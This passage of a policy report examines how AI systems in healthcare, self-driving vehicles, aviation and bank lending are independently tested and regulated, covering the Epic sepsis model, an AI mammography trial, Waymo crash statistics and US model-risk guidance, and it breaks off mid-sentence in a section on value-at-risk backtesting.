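In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) checked the scores of Epic's sepsis model for 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine. The model ranked a patient who developed sepsis above one who did not 63% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Epic's fact sheet had given 76% to 83%, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic’s widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds*. The model would have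 triggered alerts for 18% of the stays and still missed 67% of the patients with sepsis. It flagged only 183 patients, 7% of those with sepsis, whose doctors had not given antibiotics in time.

One of the researchers said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but defined sepsis differently, using billing codes (Michigan Medicine's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*). In the template's terms, Epic and the researchers had measured different failures F. The model also took antibiotic orders as input, so a high score could partly reflect a doctor's existing suspicion of sepsis.

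Epic released a second version in November 2022. It uses a different kind of model, a clinical definition of sepsis and training on each hospital's own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient visits at four US health systems, again including Michigan:

| At Michigan | Version 1, 2018–19 | Version 2, 2024–25 |
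|---|---|---|
| Septic patient ranked above another patient | 63% | 82% |
| Septic patients flagged before onset | 33% | 60% |
| Other patients flagged by mistake | 17% | 17% |
| Flagged patients who developed sepsis | 12% | 13% |

Version 2 caught nearly twice as many septic patients as version 1 at the same rate of false alarms. The two studies used different definitions of sepsis and different mixes of patients, but version 2 also outperformed version 1 when both were tested on the same patients at all four systems.

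The 60% depends partly on which patients the model is considered able to help. On Epic's advice, the researchers left out patients who met the criteria for sepsis within an hour of arriving and before a blood count was available. At Michigan, these patients made up 30% of all septic patients. If they are counted as missed, the model caught 42%. Excluding them is reasonable for a product meant to predict later sepsis, but a hospital that expects help with new arrivals needs to know they were left out.

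The appropriate alert threshold also differed between hospitals. To catch 60% of septic patients, Michigan had to set it at 14 points out of 100, and Emory Healthcare in Georgia at 37. A hospital that copied Emory's setting could miss many more patients than it expected. As of August 2025, more than 100 organisations still used the first version.

### A randomised trial in breast screening

A sepsis alert can be accurate and still not help anyone, for example if the doctor has already started treatment. A randomised trial tests whether using the alert helps patients.

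*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening...* (Gommers et al., 2026) reports the full results of a trial with about 106,000 women in Sweden. For half of them, an AI program scored each mammogram for cancer risk and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist then read most of the images, and two read those with the highest scores. For the other half, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI, which is the usual practice in Sweden.

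Screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and did not cause more false alarms. Interim results had shown that AI cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

Finding more cancers is not always a benefit, because some grow so slowly that they would never have caused harm. The trial therefore also counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings. These include tumours that the radiologists missed and fast-growing ones that appeared later. There were 82 in the AI group and 93 in the other group, a 12% lower rate with AI. The difference was not statistically significant, and the data are compatible with anything from a 35% fall to an 18% rise.

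The trial showed that AI did not raise the rate by more than 20%, which is what the researchers had designed it to test. Proving a reduction is much harder. If the true reduction is 12%, a trial would need roughly 1.1 million women for an 80% chance of detecting it.

Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group than in the control group, but the AI group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. The control group's next screening round may reveal some of the other 65, and some may never have needed treatment. Follow-up over several rounds could help to distinguish cancers found earlier from those that didn't need treatment.

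The result may not apply in other settings, because the trial used one program and one type of mammography machine, in a country where two radiologists normally read each image. In the United States, usually only one does, so a clinic there could not expect the same reduction in work.

### Simulated patients

Microsoft's MAI-DxO runs language models in several roles, such as proposing diagnoses, choosing tests and looking for mistakes. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026) describes a study in *Science* in which the system and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

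These large differences are good evidence that the system can reason through a difficult case, but they do not measure its accuracy in a clinic. The journal publishes such cases because they are unusual and instructive, and a generalist would normally refer these patients to a specialist.

Suppose a clinic sees 10,000 patients, of whom 10 are as hard to diagnose as the journal's cases. At the published rates, the system would get about eight of the 10 right and the physicians about four. If the system were right about 97% of the other patients and the physicians about 98%, the system would make roughly 100 more errors among them, far outweighing its four extra correct diagnoses. The 97% and 98% are invented. The true difference could favour the system, and results on the hard cases give almost no information about it.

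The emergency cases are closer to ordinary practice, but they too were simulated. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), an earlier Microsoft paper, describes a previous version of the simulation, in which a language model with access to the case report answered questions and generated plausible results for tests the report did not mention. Real patients may forget symptoms or describe them badly, and a real doctor has to notice a rash before anyone can ask what it means. None of the hard cases in that paper involved a healthy person, so the test could not measure how often the system would diagnose disease in healthy people. A trial in which the system advises doctors on new patients would address most of these gaps.

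### Monitoring after sale

Makers have to tell the FDA about certain injuries and malfunctions, and hospitals and doctors can report problems too. Ren and colleagues searched these reports, along with safety notices from 18 European countries, and found none for 826 of the 903 devices. Makers had recalled 22 of these 826, about half of all the recalled devices in the study. The search may have missed some reports because it matched devices by name, but AI errors are also easy to overlook. If a program fails to mark a tumour, the radiologist may never learn it was there, and has no obvious malfunction to report.

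A hospital may also struggle to detect a decline in a program's accuracy from its own cases alone. Suppose a program misses 10% of tumours and the hospital has 50 patients with tumours a year. It expects five misses and investigates if there are ten or more, which would happen by chance in about 2.5% of years. If the miss rate doubles to 20%, the hospital has only a 56% chance of reaching ten misses in a year. If twenty such hospitals pooled their counts, they would see about 200 misses instead of 100, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance.

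Hospitals can get a quicker warning by tracking how often the program flags a scan. If that rate drops from 8% to 3% in the week after a scanner update, they should investigate without waiting for the diagnoses.

A program that influences care makes its own errors harder to count. When a sepsis alert leads to early antibiotics, the patient may never develop sepsis, and the useful alert then looks like a false one. An alert can also prompt the tests and antibiotics that count towards the definition of sepsis, which makes the alert look more accurate than it was.

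The dispute in the United States is about how much of this monitoring the government should require. In September 2025, the FDA asked for comments on how to measure AI devices' performance in use, and Congress later told it to report whether it needs new powers. Paragon Health Institute's *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance* (2025) proposes extra monitoring only for devices whose output is unpredictable and could cause real harm. This would save effort on simple tools, but with so few reports, it is hard to know in advance which devices will behave predictably in other hospitals.

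### Assurance laboratories

Most small hospitals lack the staff to test a program themselves. In *A Nationwide Network of Health AI Assurance Laboratories* (2023), Shah, Halamka and colleagues proposed a shared network of laboratories, run by public and private organisations, that would test models on data from many places and help monitor them later. Two federal officials, one from the FDA, co-wrote the paper. The Coalition for Health AI, a group of hospitals and companies, took up the idea.

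Republican members of Congress objected in 2024 that large technology companies and hospital systems could judge their competitors' products. They also feared that start-ups would have to pay for the tests. The first objection is serious, because a hospital system that sells AI tools gains if a laboratory it runs is slow to approve a rival's. Assigning laboratories at random and paying them from a common fund would reduce this conflict of interest, and this approach worked for pollution audits in Gujarat.

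A central test also cannot establish how a program will perform at a particular hospital. Nigam Shah and Michael Pencina, who co-wrote the laboratory proposal, had already helped write *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation* (2023), which argues for repeated checks at each site. The Epic results support this, since the same product needed very different thresholds at Michigan and Emory. A laboratory could still reject poor products before hundreds of hospitals bought them, and could give small hospitals a ready-made test to run on their own records.

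### Language-model tools outside the device rules

Many of the language-model products that hospitals use never go through FDA review. The Congressional Research Service reported in June 2026 that the FDA did not appear to have authorised any device based on generative AI, which produces new text or images. In March, the FDA had given a patient-facing application from RecovryAI a "breakthrough" designation, which can speed up review but does not permit sale.

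US law excludes several kinds of software from the definition of a medical device, including software for administration, patient records and general wellness. It also excludes some software that advises professionals, if they can independently review the basis for its recommendations. A general chatbot is usually not regulated as a medical device either, because its maker does not offer it for diagnosing or treating disease, even though many people use it for that.

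In January 2026, the FDA relaxed its approach further. It will no longer enforce the device rules against certain decision-support tools that give a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the tool meets the other conditions (Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026)).

The legal exclusion for advice depends on doctors being able to check that advice, which is a weak safeguard for language models. A model's written reasons can omit what influenced its answer, and even doctors trained in using AI often follow its incorrect advice. A tool that cites the guideline it used and opens the relevant passage comes much closer to meeting this condition, as long as doctors have time to read the passage.

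In August 2026, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on generative AI devices. It proposes judging risk by how independently a device acts and how serious the consequences of an error would be. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports this approach but wants it to exclude software that the law does not treat as a device. The FDA's paper has drawn more than 500 comments with widely differing advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*.

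Some people would regulate medical AI systems more like health professionals than like devices, but a language model's abilities are too uneven for a licensing exam to establish what it can do. Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, wants Congress to create separate rules for AI that academic hospitals develop and use themselves, according to RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*.

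Until such rules exist, the hospital is often the only independent checker of these tools. It can run a new tool for a few weeks without showing the output to the treating doctors, and have other doctors compare the output with the patients' records. This takes staff time, but it gives the hospital an error rate for its own patients before the tool can harm any of them.

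## Independent evidence in transport

Outsiders can check a robotaxi company's safety record far more easily than they can check a hospital's software, because a car crash that injures someone usually leaves a police report, while a missed tumour can go unnoticed for years. This evidence is available only once the cars are on the road, so regulators also have to decide what a maker must show beforehand.

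### The UN rules for automated driving

On 24 June 2026, the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted the first global rules for self-driving vehicles. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that approve vehicles before sale, such as Japan and the members of the EU. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 has much the same content but belongs to a separate agreement that also includes the United States. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that both cover systems from Level 3 upwards, including cars whose driver must take over on request.

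Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the January draft, describes the main duties. Each addresses a kind of problem that has already occurred or could easily occur:

| Duty | What the maker has to do | A problem it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Safety management system | Manage safety from design to retirement, and undergo regular audits | Uber's test division had no safety department before the Tempe crash |
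| Safety case | Argue from evidence that no unreasonable risk remains | Good test results may not add up to a safe vehicle |
| Credible test environments | Show how far simulations can be relied on | A simulator may misjudge braking on wet leaves |
| Data recording | Store safety data that investigators can retrieve and nobody can easily alter | Tesla told the *Benavides* plaintiffs that it did not have the crash data |
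| In-service reporting | Monitor the vehicles and report safety problems to the authorities | California's regulator said Cruise had shown it only part of a crash video |

UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reported that the rules were expected to take effect in about a month, but the procedure for Regulation No. 185 takes longer. A treaty notice from the United Nations (2026) gives member countries six months from 30 July to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation will enter into force at the end of January 2027.

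The other text does not change national law by itself. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each country is expected to start its own process for adopting some or all of it, and to notify the forum if it cannot. Sidley thinks the United States almost certainly will not copy the text into its regulations.

### Judgement instead of fixed tests

The new rules rely more on the management system, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests, as a Japanese delegate told the forum in March (session report reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems*, 2026). For example, the draft requires that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision", but it sets no maximum crash rate and does not require any particular technology.

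The main argument for safety cases is that a car can pass every fixed test and then fail in a situation the tests did not include. The EU met this problem when it drafted its approval rules for fully automated vehicles, which became *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022). The European Transport Safety Council, a campaign group, objected that the listed tests mostly concerned other vehicles, although the rules also covered city streets full of pedestrians and cyclists (ETSC). A maker that knows the tests can also tune its software to them. A safety case has to cover the places where the maker wants to operate, and it can change when the technology does.

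The drawback is that approval depends heavily on the judgement of whoever reads the case. Automated driving must be at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver", but draft guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs lets each maker explain how it defines and applies that standard, and favours no single method. In the template Pr(F | D) ≤ r, the maker must describe the conditions D and supply evidence, but is left much of the choice of r, so two companies could meet the same regulation with quite different crash rates.

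Countries that apply the regulation generally recognise one another's approvals, so a lenient authority in one country is a problem for the others too. The authority also needs staff who can find the weak step in a long technical argument written by people who know the vehicle much better than they do. This is becoming harder as companies adopt end-to-end systems, in which one AI model does everything from perception to steering. GlobalAutoRegs lists an October 2026 paper in which Japan warns that such systems make decisions hard to inspect, failures hard to reproduce and the causes of accidents hard to find.

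Regulators can combine compulsory tests with a safety case. The UN rules allow authorities to demand demonstrations and additional tests, and China told the working group that its national version would contain more detailed provisions. A short set of compulsory tests, with details that change each time, would give the public a minimum standard for comparison. The safety case would still have to cover everything else. The FIA, the international federation of motoring clubs, similarly describes the rules as a beginning in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) and says the true test will come from experience on the road.

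### Crash reports in the United States

In the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles, no federal safety standard yet covers how an automated system drives. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reported in July that the government was developing requirements for this. The standard may differ considerably from the UN rules because US law requires vehicle standards to be objective. NHTSA expects to identify driving skills that it can assess with repeatable tests.

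For now, NHTSA depends on a crash-reporting order that it first issued in 2021 and relaxed in 2025. Its *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) sets out the current version. A company has five days to report a crash involving an automated driving system if someone dies or goes to hospital, an airbag deploys, a vehicle is towed away, or a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user is hit. Less serious crashes go into a monthly report if the expected damage exceeds $1,000, or if the automated vehicle hit something or was the only vehicle involved.

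The order covers crashes in which the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. This stops a company from leaving out a crash because the software handed over control just before it happened. NHTSA publishes the reports every month, after removing personal details and information that companies claim is confidential.

Several commenters asked NHTSA to require mileage, near-miss reports and independent verification of what companies submit, but it declined. It says the order is an early-warning tool for finding defects and was not designed for "apples-to-apples" comparisons between companies. That purpose is reasonable, and NHTSA can demand mileage in an investigation, but outsiders cannot calculate a crash rate from crash counts alone. A company with 50 crashes in 10 million miles has five times the crash rate of one with 100 crashes in 100 million.

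### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

Waymo voluntarily publishes the missing mileage. In June, Waymo (2026) reported more than 220 million driverless miles up to the end of March, with 94% fewer crashes causing serious or fatal injuries than human drivers would have had. The company's safety data page now covers 271.3 million miles up to the end of June in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta.

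| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

The counts follow from the percentages and differences that Waymo publishes, and the intervals do not include uncertainty in the human crash rate. With 3 observed crashes, the long-run average could plausibly be between 0.6 and 8.8. Dividing this range by the 58 crashes expected at the human rate gives 1% to 15% of that rate, or a reduction of 85% to 99%.

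The crash rate for human drivers is harder to calculate. Waymo's researchers take police-reported crashes of passenger vehicles in the counties where the company operates, leave out freeways, and divide by state estimates of miles driven. They count crashed vehicles rather than crashes. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, that is one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. A robotaxi company counts its own car every time it crashes, so the rate per vehicle is the fair comparison.

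They also adjust for where the cars drive. Suppose human drivers have six injury crashes per million miles in a city centre and two in the suburbs. If they drive a quarter of their miles in the centre, the city's average is three. A robotaxi fleet that drives three-quarters of its miles in the centre should be compared with a human rate of five, not three.

The last adjustment accounts for crashes that nobody reports to the police. These make up 32% of human injury crashes according to a federal estimate, so Waymo raises the human rate for "any reported injury" by 47% (1/0.68 = 1.47). Without this correction, the reduction would be 74% instead of 82%. Waymo does not apply this correction to the more serious categories.

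### What outsiders can check

The peer-reviewed papers behind Waymo's comparison of robotaxi and human crashes have mostly Waymo authors, but any researcher can repeat the calculation with published data. They can match Waymo's list of crashes with NHTSA's database, request the police reports and recalculate the human crash rate from public records. Carol Flannagan, a University of Michigan researcher quoted by Waymo, said the methods paid significant attention to the differences between human and robotaxi data.

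The mileage figures come only from Waymo, but the company would need to have overstated them more than fivefold for the difference in injury crashes to disappear. The number of vehicles covered by its November recalls, 4,488, allows a rough outside check. Waymo says its cars drive more than 4 million miles a week, which comes to about 130 miles per car per day, a plausible distance for a taxi.

The crash counts are better documented but could still be slightly low. The order's criteria appear to leave out a crash in which another car hits a Waymo, causes less than $1,000 of damage and injures someone, but not badly enough to need a hospital. Waymo also doesn't count a crash as a serious-injury crash until it has the police report. If ten crashes still awaiting reports turned out to be serious, the reduction in serious-injury crashes would be 78% instead of 95%.

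### Objections to the comparison

Critics point out that the figures provide little evidence about deaths, and Waymo agrees that it has driven too few miles to compare deaths separately. Its total is close to the 275 million miles it would need, with no deaths, to show that it matches the national rate for human drivers. But at least two people died in 2025 in crashes where another vehicle hit a driverless Waymo. With two deaths, it would need about 580 million miles, which the fleet would reach around the end of 2027 at its current pace if nobody else died. Waymo also cites its own simulations of past fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who started them, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results depend on how realistic the simulations are.

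The result also depends on which human drivers Waymo is compared with. Waymo's benchmark includes people who were drunk, tired or driving old cars, while the UN rules refer to a competent and careful driver. The company replies that nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive, so nobody can calculate their crash rate. That is true, but the comparison still shows that such drivers would need an injury-crash rate of about 18% of the average to match Waymo.

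Newer cars explain little of the safety gap between Waymo's robotaxis and human drivers. Swiss Re, a reinsurance company working with Waymo, studied insurance claims over 25 million miles and found that the robotaxis had 90% fewer injury claims than human drivers of recent models. The finding is useful support because it comes from claims instead of police reports, although Waymo took part in the study.

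The comparison excludes freeways, which may account for a third of a human driver's weekly driving, and none of its five areas gets much snow. It also does not adjust for the time of day, although human crash rates are higher late at night. San Francisco accounts for more than half of the expected serious crashes, but the result does not depend on that city. Without it, Waymo had one serious crash where human drivers would have had about 25. The result cannot be extended to Waymo's freeway driving, which the company has suspended, or to winter driving in a city such as Minneapolis.

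Waymo also pools data from all its software versions, so the combined record may not describe the current version. The two latest data updates partly address this problem. Between the end of March and the end of June, the expected number of serious crashes rose from about 50 to 58, while Waymo's count stayed at 3. If no police reports are outstanding, the data from that quarter alone support a reduction of at least about 60%.

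The improvement varies by type of crash. Waymo had 7 pedestrian injury crashes where 93 were expected, but 88 front-to-rear injury crashes where 169 were expected. Front-to-rear crashes make up almost half of its injury total. Waymo does not publish who was at fault, so these figures cannot show whether other drivers were inattentive or whether the robotaxis sometimes braked in ways that surprised them.

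The most serious limitation of crash statistics is that they omit dangerous behaviour that does not cause a crash. A robotaxi that passes a stopped school bus, drives into a closed freeway lane or delays an ambulance adds nothing to the total unless it hits something. Law360's *NHTSA Says AVs Must Stop Interfering With First Responders* reports that the US Department of Transportation has told developers to fix the last of these problems, calling a vehicle that cannot interact safely with emergency crews a danger to the public. The safety engineer Philip Koopman has long argued that a good average safety record does not excuse negligent driving in particular situations.

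Waymo's reply covers part of this objection, because the crash counts if a robotaxi stops in the road and another car runs into it. Regulators need other measures for the rest. The UN rules will require makers to report "critical and significant occurrences", according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. The European Commission has tested indicators of crash risk on recorded human driving that included 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. When risk was measured by the gap to the vehicle ahead, a crash ranked as riskier than normal driving 88% of the time. This measure could help detect tailgating, but not a car that passes a stopped school bus.

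### What other operators disclose

Few competitors publish enough data for the same calculation. Tesla has published miles between collisions for its driver-assistance software, but a person supervises that software and can prevent its mistakes. Throughout 2025, Tesla withheld the descriptions of its Austin robotaxi crashes in NHTSA's database as confidential, so readers could see that a crash had happened but not how. Before General Motors ended Cruise's robotaxi business in 2024, Cruise had paid for a University of Michigan benchmark based on human ride-hailing drivers, who are a closer match for a taxi than the general public. The underlying mileage was private, so outsiders could not repeat the work in full.

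European data are even scarcer. In *Europe is driving blind into the era of assisted driving*, Antonio Avenoso (2026), the head of the European Transport Safety Council, complains that driver-assistance software has advanced but the way Europe monitors safety has not changed to match. The UN rules will give authorities more information about fully automated vehicles, but outsiders will benefit only if those authorities publish it. Crash descriptions and mileage by area would be enough to start with, and Waymo's example suggests that a company can release both without revealing its software.

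### Machine learning in aircraft

Aviation regulators require much more evidence before a system enters service, and the usual evidence does not suit machine learning. Under DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, developers link every requirement to the code that implements it. For the most critical software, they must also test every decision in the code. A neural network's code is mostly a short routine that multiplies and adds, and testing it with a single image may run nearly all of it. The network's behaviour depends on its learned parameters, and nobody can link a particular parameter to a requirement.

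EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, has developed a method called learning assurance, which extends these links to the data. Suppose a company builds a camera system that helps pilots find the runway:

1. The company states the operating conditions, such as daylight, visibility above 5 km and paved runways.
2. It works out which images the training and test data must contain, and checks that they do.
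3. It trains the network and tests it on separate data, preferably from airports absent from the training data.
4. It installs the network on the aircraft's computer and tests it again, because compression or rounding may have changed its answers.
5. It checks the complete system against the original requirements.

In step 3, the company must count approaches, not images, because images from one approach are nearly identical. If the camera takes ten images a second, 1,000 one-minute approaches produce 600,000 images but only about 1,000 independent cases. If there are no failures in these cases, the company can claim a failure rate of at most 0.3% of approaches.

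EASA sorts AI systems by how much they leave to people. Level 1 systems assist a person, for example by pointing out a runway. Level 2 systems work with a person and may carry out actions, but the person can oversee and override them. Level 3 systems act on their own, and a person either steps in only after an alert or cannot step in. EASA's 2024 guidance covers Levels 1 and 2, and only models that stop learning before they enter service. The US Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 roadmap likewise distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed, from AI that keeps learning.

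The detailed rules are not finished. In November 2025, EASA proposed its first specifications for trustworthy AI, again for Levels 1 and 2, and took comments until February 2026. It planned a second proposal to apply them to particular areas of aviation. Two standards bodies, SAE in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe, have been working since 2019 on a joint development standard, ARP6983/ED-324. It was still a draft when EASA published its first proposal, and its first edition covers models trained in advance on labelled examples. Without a finished standard, a manufacturer has to agree with the authority on what evidence will be enough for each project.

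Cars already carry passengers with nobody at the wheel, while aviation is more cautious. Their safety records make this difference easier to justify. Human drivers kill about 40,000 people a year on US roads, which leaves a lot of room for improvement, while airliners already crash so rarely that a new system could easily make them less safe. Keeping a pilot in charge brings back the risk of automation complacency, so EASA's guidance also covers human factors, including whether pilots can understand the system's output and notice its mistakes in time.

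## Independent evidence in finance

Most of the evidence on financial models comes from the banks that use them, because only the bank sees the losses from a bad credit model and nobody can tell which loan refusals were mistakes. In transport, by contrast, outsiders can usually count the crashes in which a robotaxi hits someone.

### How banks check their models

Banks call this work validation. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2, divides it into three parts. For a model that predicts defaults on personal loans, they might look like this:

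| Part | What the validators do | A problem they might find |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual soundness | Examine the design, data and assumptions | The training data come only from years of low unemployment |
| Outcomes analysis | Compare predictions with what happened | Of the borrowers given a 5% risk, 8% defaulted |
| Ongoing monitoring | Check whether the model still works as customers and markets change | A new app has attracted much younger applicants |

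Supervisors expect "effective challenge" of models, which requires the expertise to find faults and the independence and standing to get the model changed. At large banks, validators usually work in a separate unit from the developers.

JPMorgan Chase had an independent model-review unit in January 2012, when its London traders adopted a new model of how much they could lose in a day. The new model roughly halved the estimated risk. One of its spreadsheets mistakenly divided the change in a rate by the sum of the old and new rates instead of their average. For a rise from 2% to 3%, that gives 20% instead of 40%. The reviewers approved the model without finding the mistake, and the traders lost about $6.2 billion that year, mostly for other reasons. In its 2013 report on the losses, JPMorgan found some evidence that the reviewers had hurried because the traders' office was pressing for approval.

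A bank's validators can read the code, see the data and question the developers, so they have better access than most outside auditors. But they answer to the same top management as the developers, so their work on an in-house model is still a first-party check. Bank supervisors are a third party with legal powers to inspect. They mostly examine whether the bank's validation process works and look closely at only some of its models. In the United States, their findings about a particular bank are also confidential. An applicant who is refused a loan therefore benefits from independent oversight of the validation process but cannot find out whether anyone independent has tested the model used in the decision.

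### Models that the bank cannot see inside

Many banks buy their models, and the seller may keep the code, data and method secret. The principles in SR 26-2 still apply, and the bank or an outside party should validate the product. The bank can do the outcomes analysis without the code by running the model on past borrowers and comparing the predictions with their repayments. This test is fair only if the seller did not train the model on the same borrowers, which the bank may be unable to check.

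Conceptual soundness is much harder to judge from outside. If a vendor's model treats a recent change of address as a sign of risk, the bank may not notice until it starts refusing people who moved for a new job. The problem is greater with a rented language model, because the supplier can change it even if the bank changes nothing.

Small banks also have little bargaining power. Campbell (2026), in *Regulators propose new guidance on core providers*, reports regulators' complaint that the companies running banks' central systems sometimes give banks little transparency. On 11 September, four US agencies proposed new guidance on outside suppliers. The guidance would let a bank accept a supplier that cannot share some of the requested information, if other factors make up for this (Morrison Foerster, *Banking Agencies Issue Proposed Updated Third-Party Risk Management Guidance*, 2026). Banks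 could also pool their checks in a consortium, take part in a standard-setting body or consider the results of outside audits. The agencies are taking comments until 16 December (Newsroom America, *Four Federal Regulators Extend Comment Period on Third-Party Risk Management Guidance*, 2026).

Lucy (2026) reports in *Planned FDIC standards for tech vendors may help small banks* that the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) is in early talks with trade groups about an organisation to certify technology suppliers that pass voluntary checks. A shared check would spare hundreds of small banks from asking the same questions separately, and suppliers would find it harder to refuse. It could also lead all the banks to rely on the same mistake, and local testing would still be necessary, as with the proposed laboratories for medical AI.

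### The US guidance of April 2026

On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the FDIC and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) issued SR 26-2. It replaced SR 11-7, the guidance that had shaped how banks checked their models since 2011. The agencies expect it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

The new, narrower definition of a model covers only a "complex" quantitative method that uses statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into quantitative estimates. KPMG's *Model Risk Management* (2026) notes that the definition now excludes simple arithmetic and fixed rules. This saves banks from validating ordinary spreadsheets, but a hand-written rule that refuses everyone with two missed payments can turn away as many people as a statistical model.

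The guidance also states that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". The agencies had already adopted rules in 2021 against criticising banks merely for departing from guidance, so this is a smaller change than it appears. According to a footnote, they can still act if poor control of models leads to illegal, unsafe or unsound practices. An examiner therefore has to show that a missing validation led to such practices, which is harder than showing that the validation is missing.

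The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because the agencies consider them "novel and rapidly evolving", though a bank's general risk management still has to cover them. As a result, a ten-line scorecard can fall within the guidance while a language model that recommends refusing the same loan does not. This gap will matter more if banks use these systems for larger decisions. Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026) quotes the OCC's expectation that banks may consider using them for "material financial decisions".

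In April, the agencies promised to issue "in the near future" a request for information on banks' use of AI (OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026)). Such a request collects views but imposes no rules. On 9 July, CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described the request as planned, and the agencies do not appear to have issued it by early December.

The OCC has partly filled the gap on its own. On 4 November, it published *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its examiners that uses the government's new name for AI. The OCC (2026) suggests matching controls to the harm a failure could cause rather than to how sophisticated the technology is. By that measure, a simple program that can send payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super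 Intelligence* (2026) notes that the framework sets no enforceable requirements for banks.

State supervisors, who oversee about 79% of US banks, have a similar tool. In September, their umbrella group published questions, document lists and risk tiers that examiners may use (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*).

Supporters of the lighter approach think too much checking can do harm. The American Banker opinion article *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* contrasts SR 11-7, designed to reduce the risk of bad models, with SR 26-2, which recognises the risk of not using models. If a bank spends a year validating a better scorecard, it keeps using the old one and refusing good borrowers in the meantime. The article also argues that banks still have to govern generative AI.

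Critics want firmer supervision. Pape (2026) reports in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* that state attorneys general have asked Congress to take the opposite approach to agentic AI from the federal agencies. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee wants regulators to drop policies that make it harder for examiners to criticise banks. The critics have the stronger case on language models, because banks have far less experience validating them than validating scorecards.

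### Rules in the UK, Singapore and the EU

| | Main rules | Do they cover language models? | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | SR 26-2 | No, but the OCC has a separate framework for examiners | Guidance, not enforceable by itself |
| United Kingdom | Model-risk principles, in effect since May 2024 | Yes, if the system meets a broad definition of a model | Supervisors' expectations |
| Singapore | AI guidelines proposed in November 2025 | Yes, explicitly, including agents | Guidelines that can affect a firm's risk rating |
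| European Union | AI Act and banking law | Yes, if they assess people's creditworthiness | Law, with fines |

The British principles come from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises banks. The PRA counts a method as a model even if its output is qualitative, so a program that writes an assessment of a borrower's accounts could qualify. It also asks banks to consider similar controls for complex fixed rules that affect important decisions. The principles are broader than SR 26-2 on both points.

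Singapore's central bank proposed that every financial institution list its uses of AI and rate each by its possible impact, its complexity and how much the institution relies on it. The proposal would cover insurers and fund managers as well as banks.

The EU AI Act's high-risk category for credit scoring exempts fraud detection and does not cover loans to companies. Once the high-risk duties apply, a bank that uses a credit-scoring system will have to assess the system's effects on fundamental rights and notify the authority of the result, in addition to the provider's own check. For vendor models, a separate EU law on digital resilience has been more useful since January 2025. It requires contracts for services that support critical functions to give the bank and its supervisor rights to inspect and audit the supplier. SR 26-2 does not require contracts to include these rights.

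Banks that want to use their own models to calculate how much capital they need generally have to get a supervisor's permission. This approval is much closer to third-party verification than the usual check on a lending model, and it comes with a test whose result outsiders can sometimes recalculate.

### A test that outsiders can repeat

Each day, a bank with a large trading business estimates the loss it expects to exceed on only 1% of days, called the 99% value at risk. A day with a larger loss is a breach. Since the 1990s, the Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, has had banks count their breaches over about 250 trading days. A correct model should produce 250 × 1% = 2.5 breaches on average.

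Up to four breaches put the model in the green zone, five to nine put it in the yellow zone, and ten or more put it in the red zone. Under the original rules, the bank multiplied its risk estimate by at least 3 to get its capital requirement. The multiplier rose to 3.4 at five breaches and to 4 at ten.

If breaches are independent and each day has a probability p of one, the chance of exactly k breaches is

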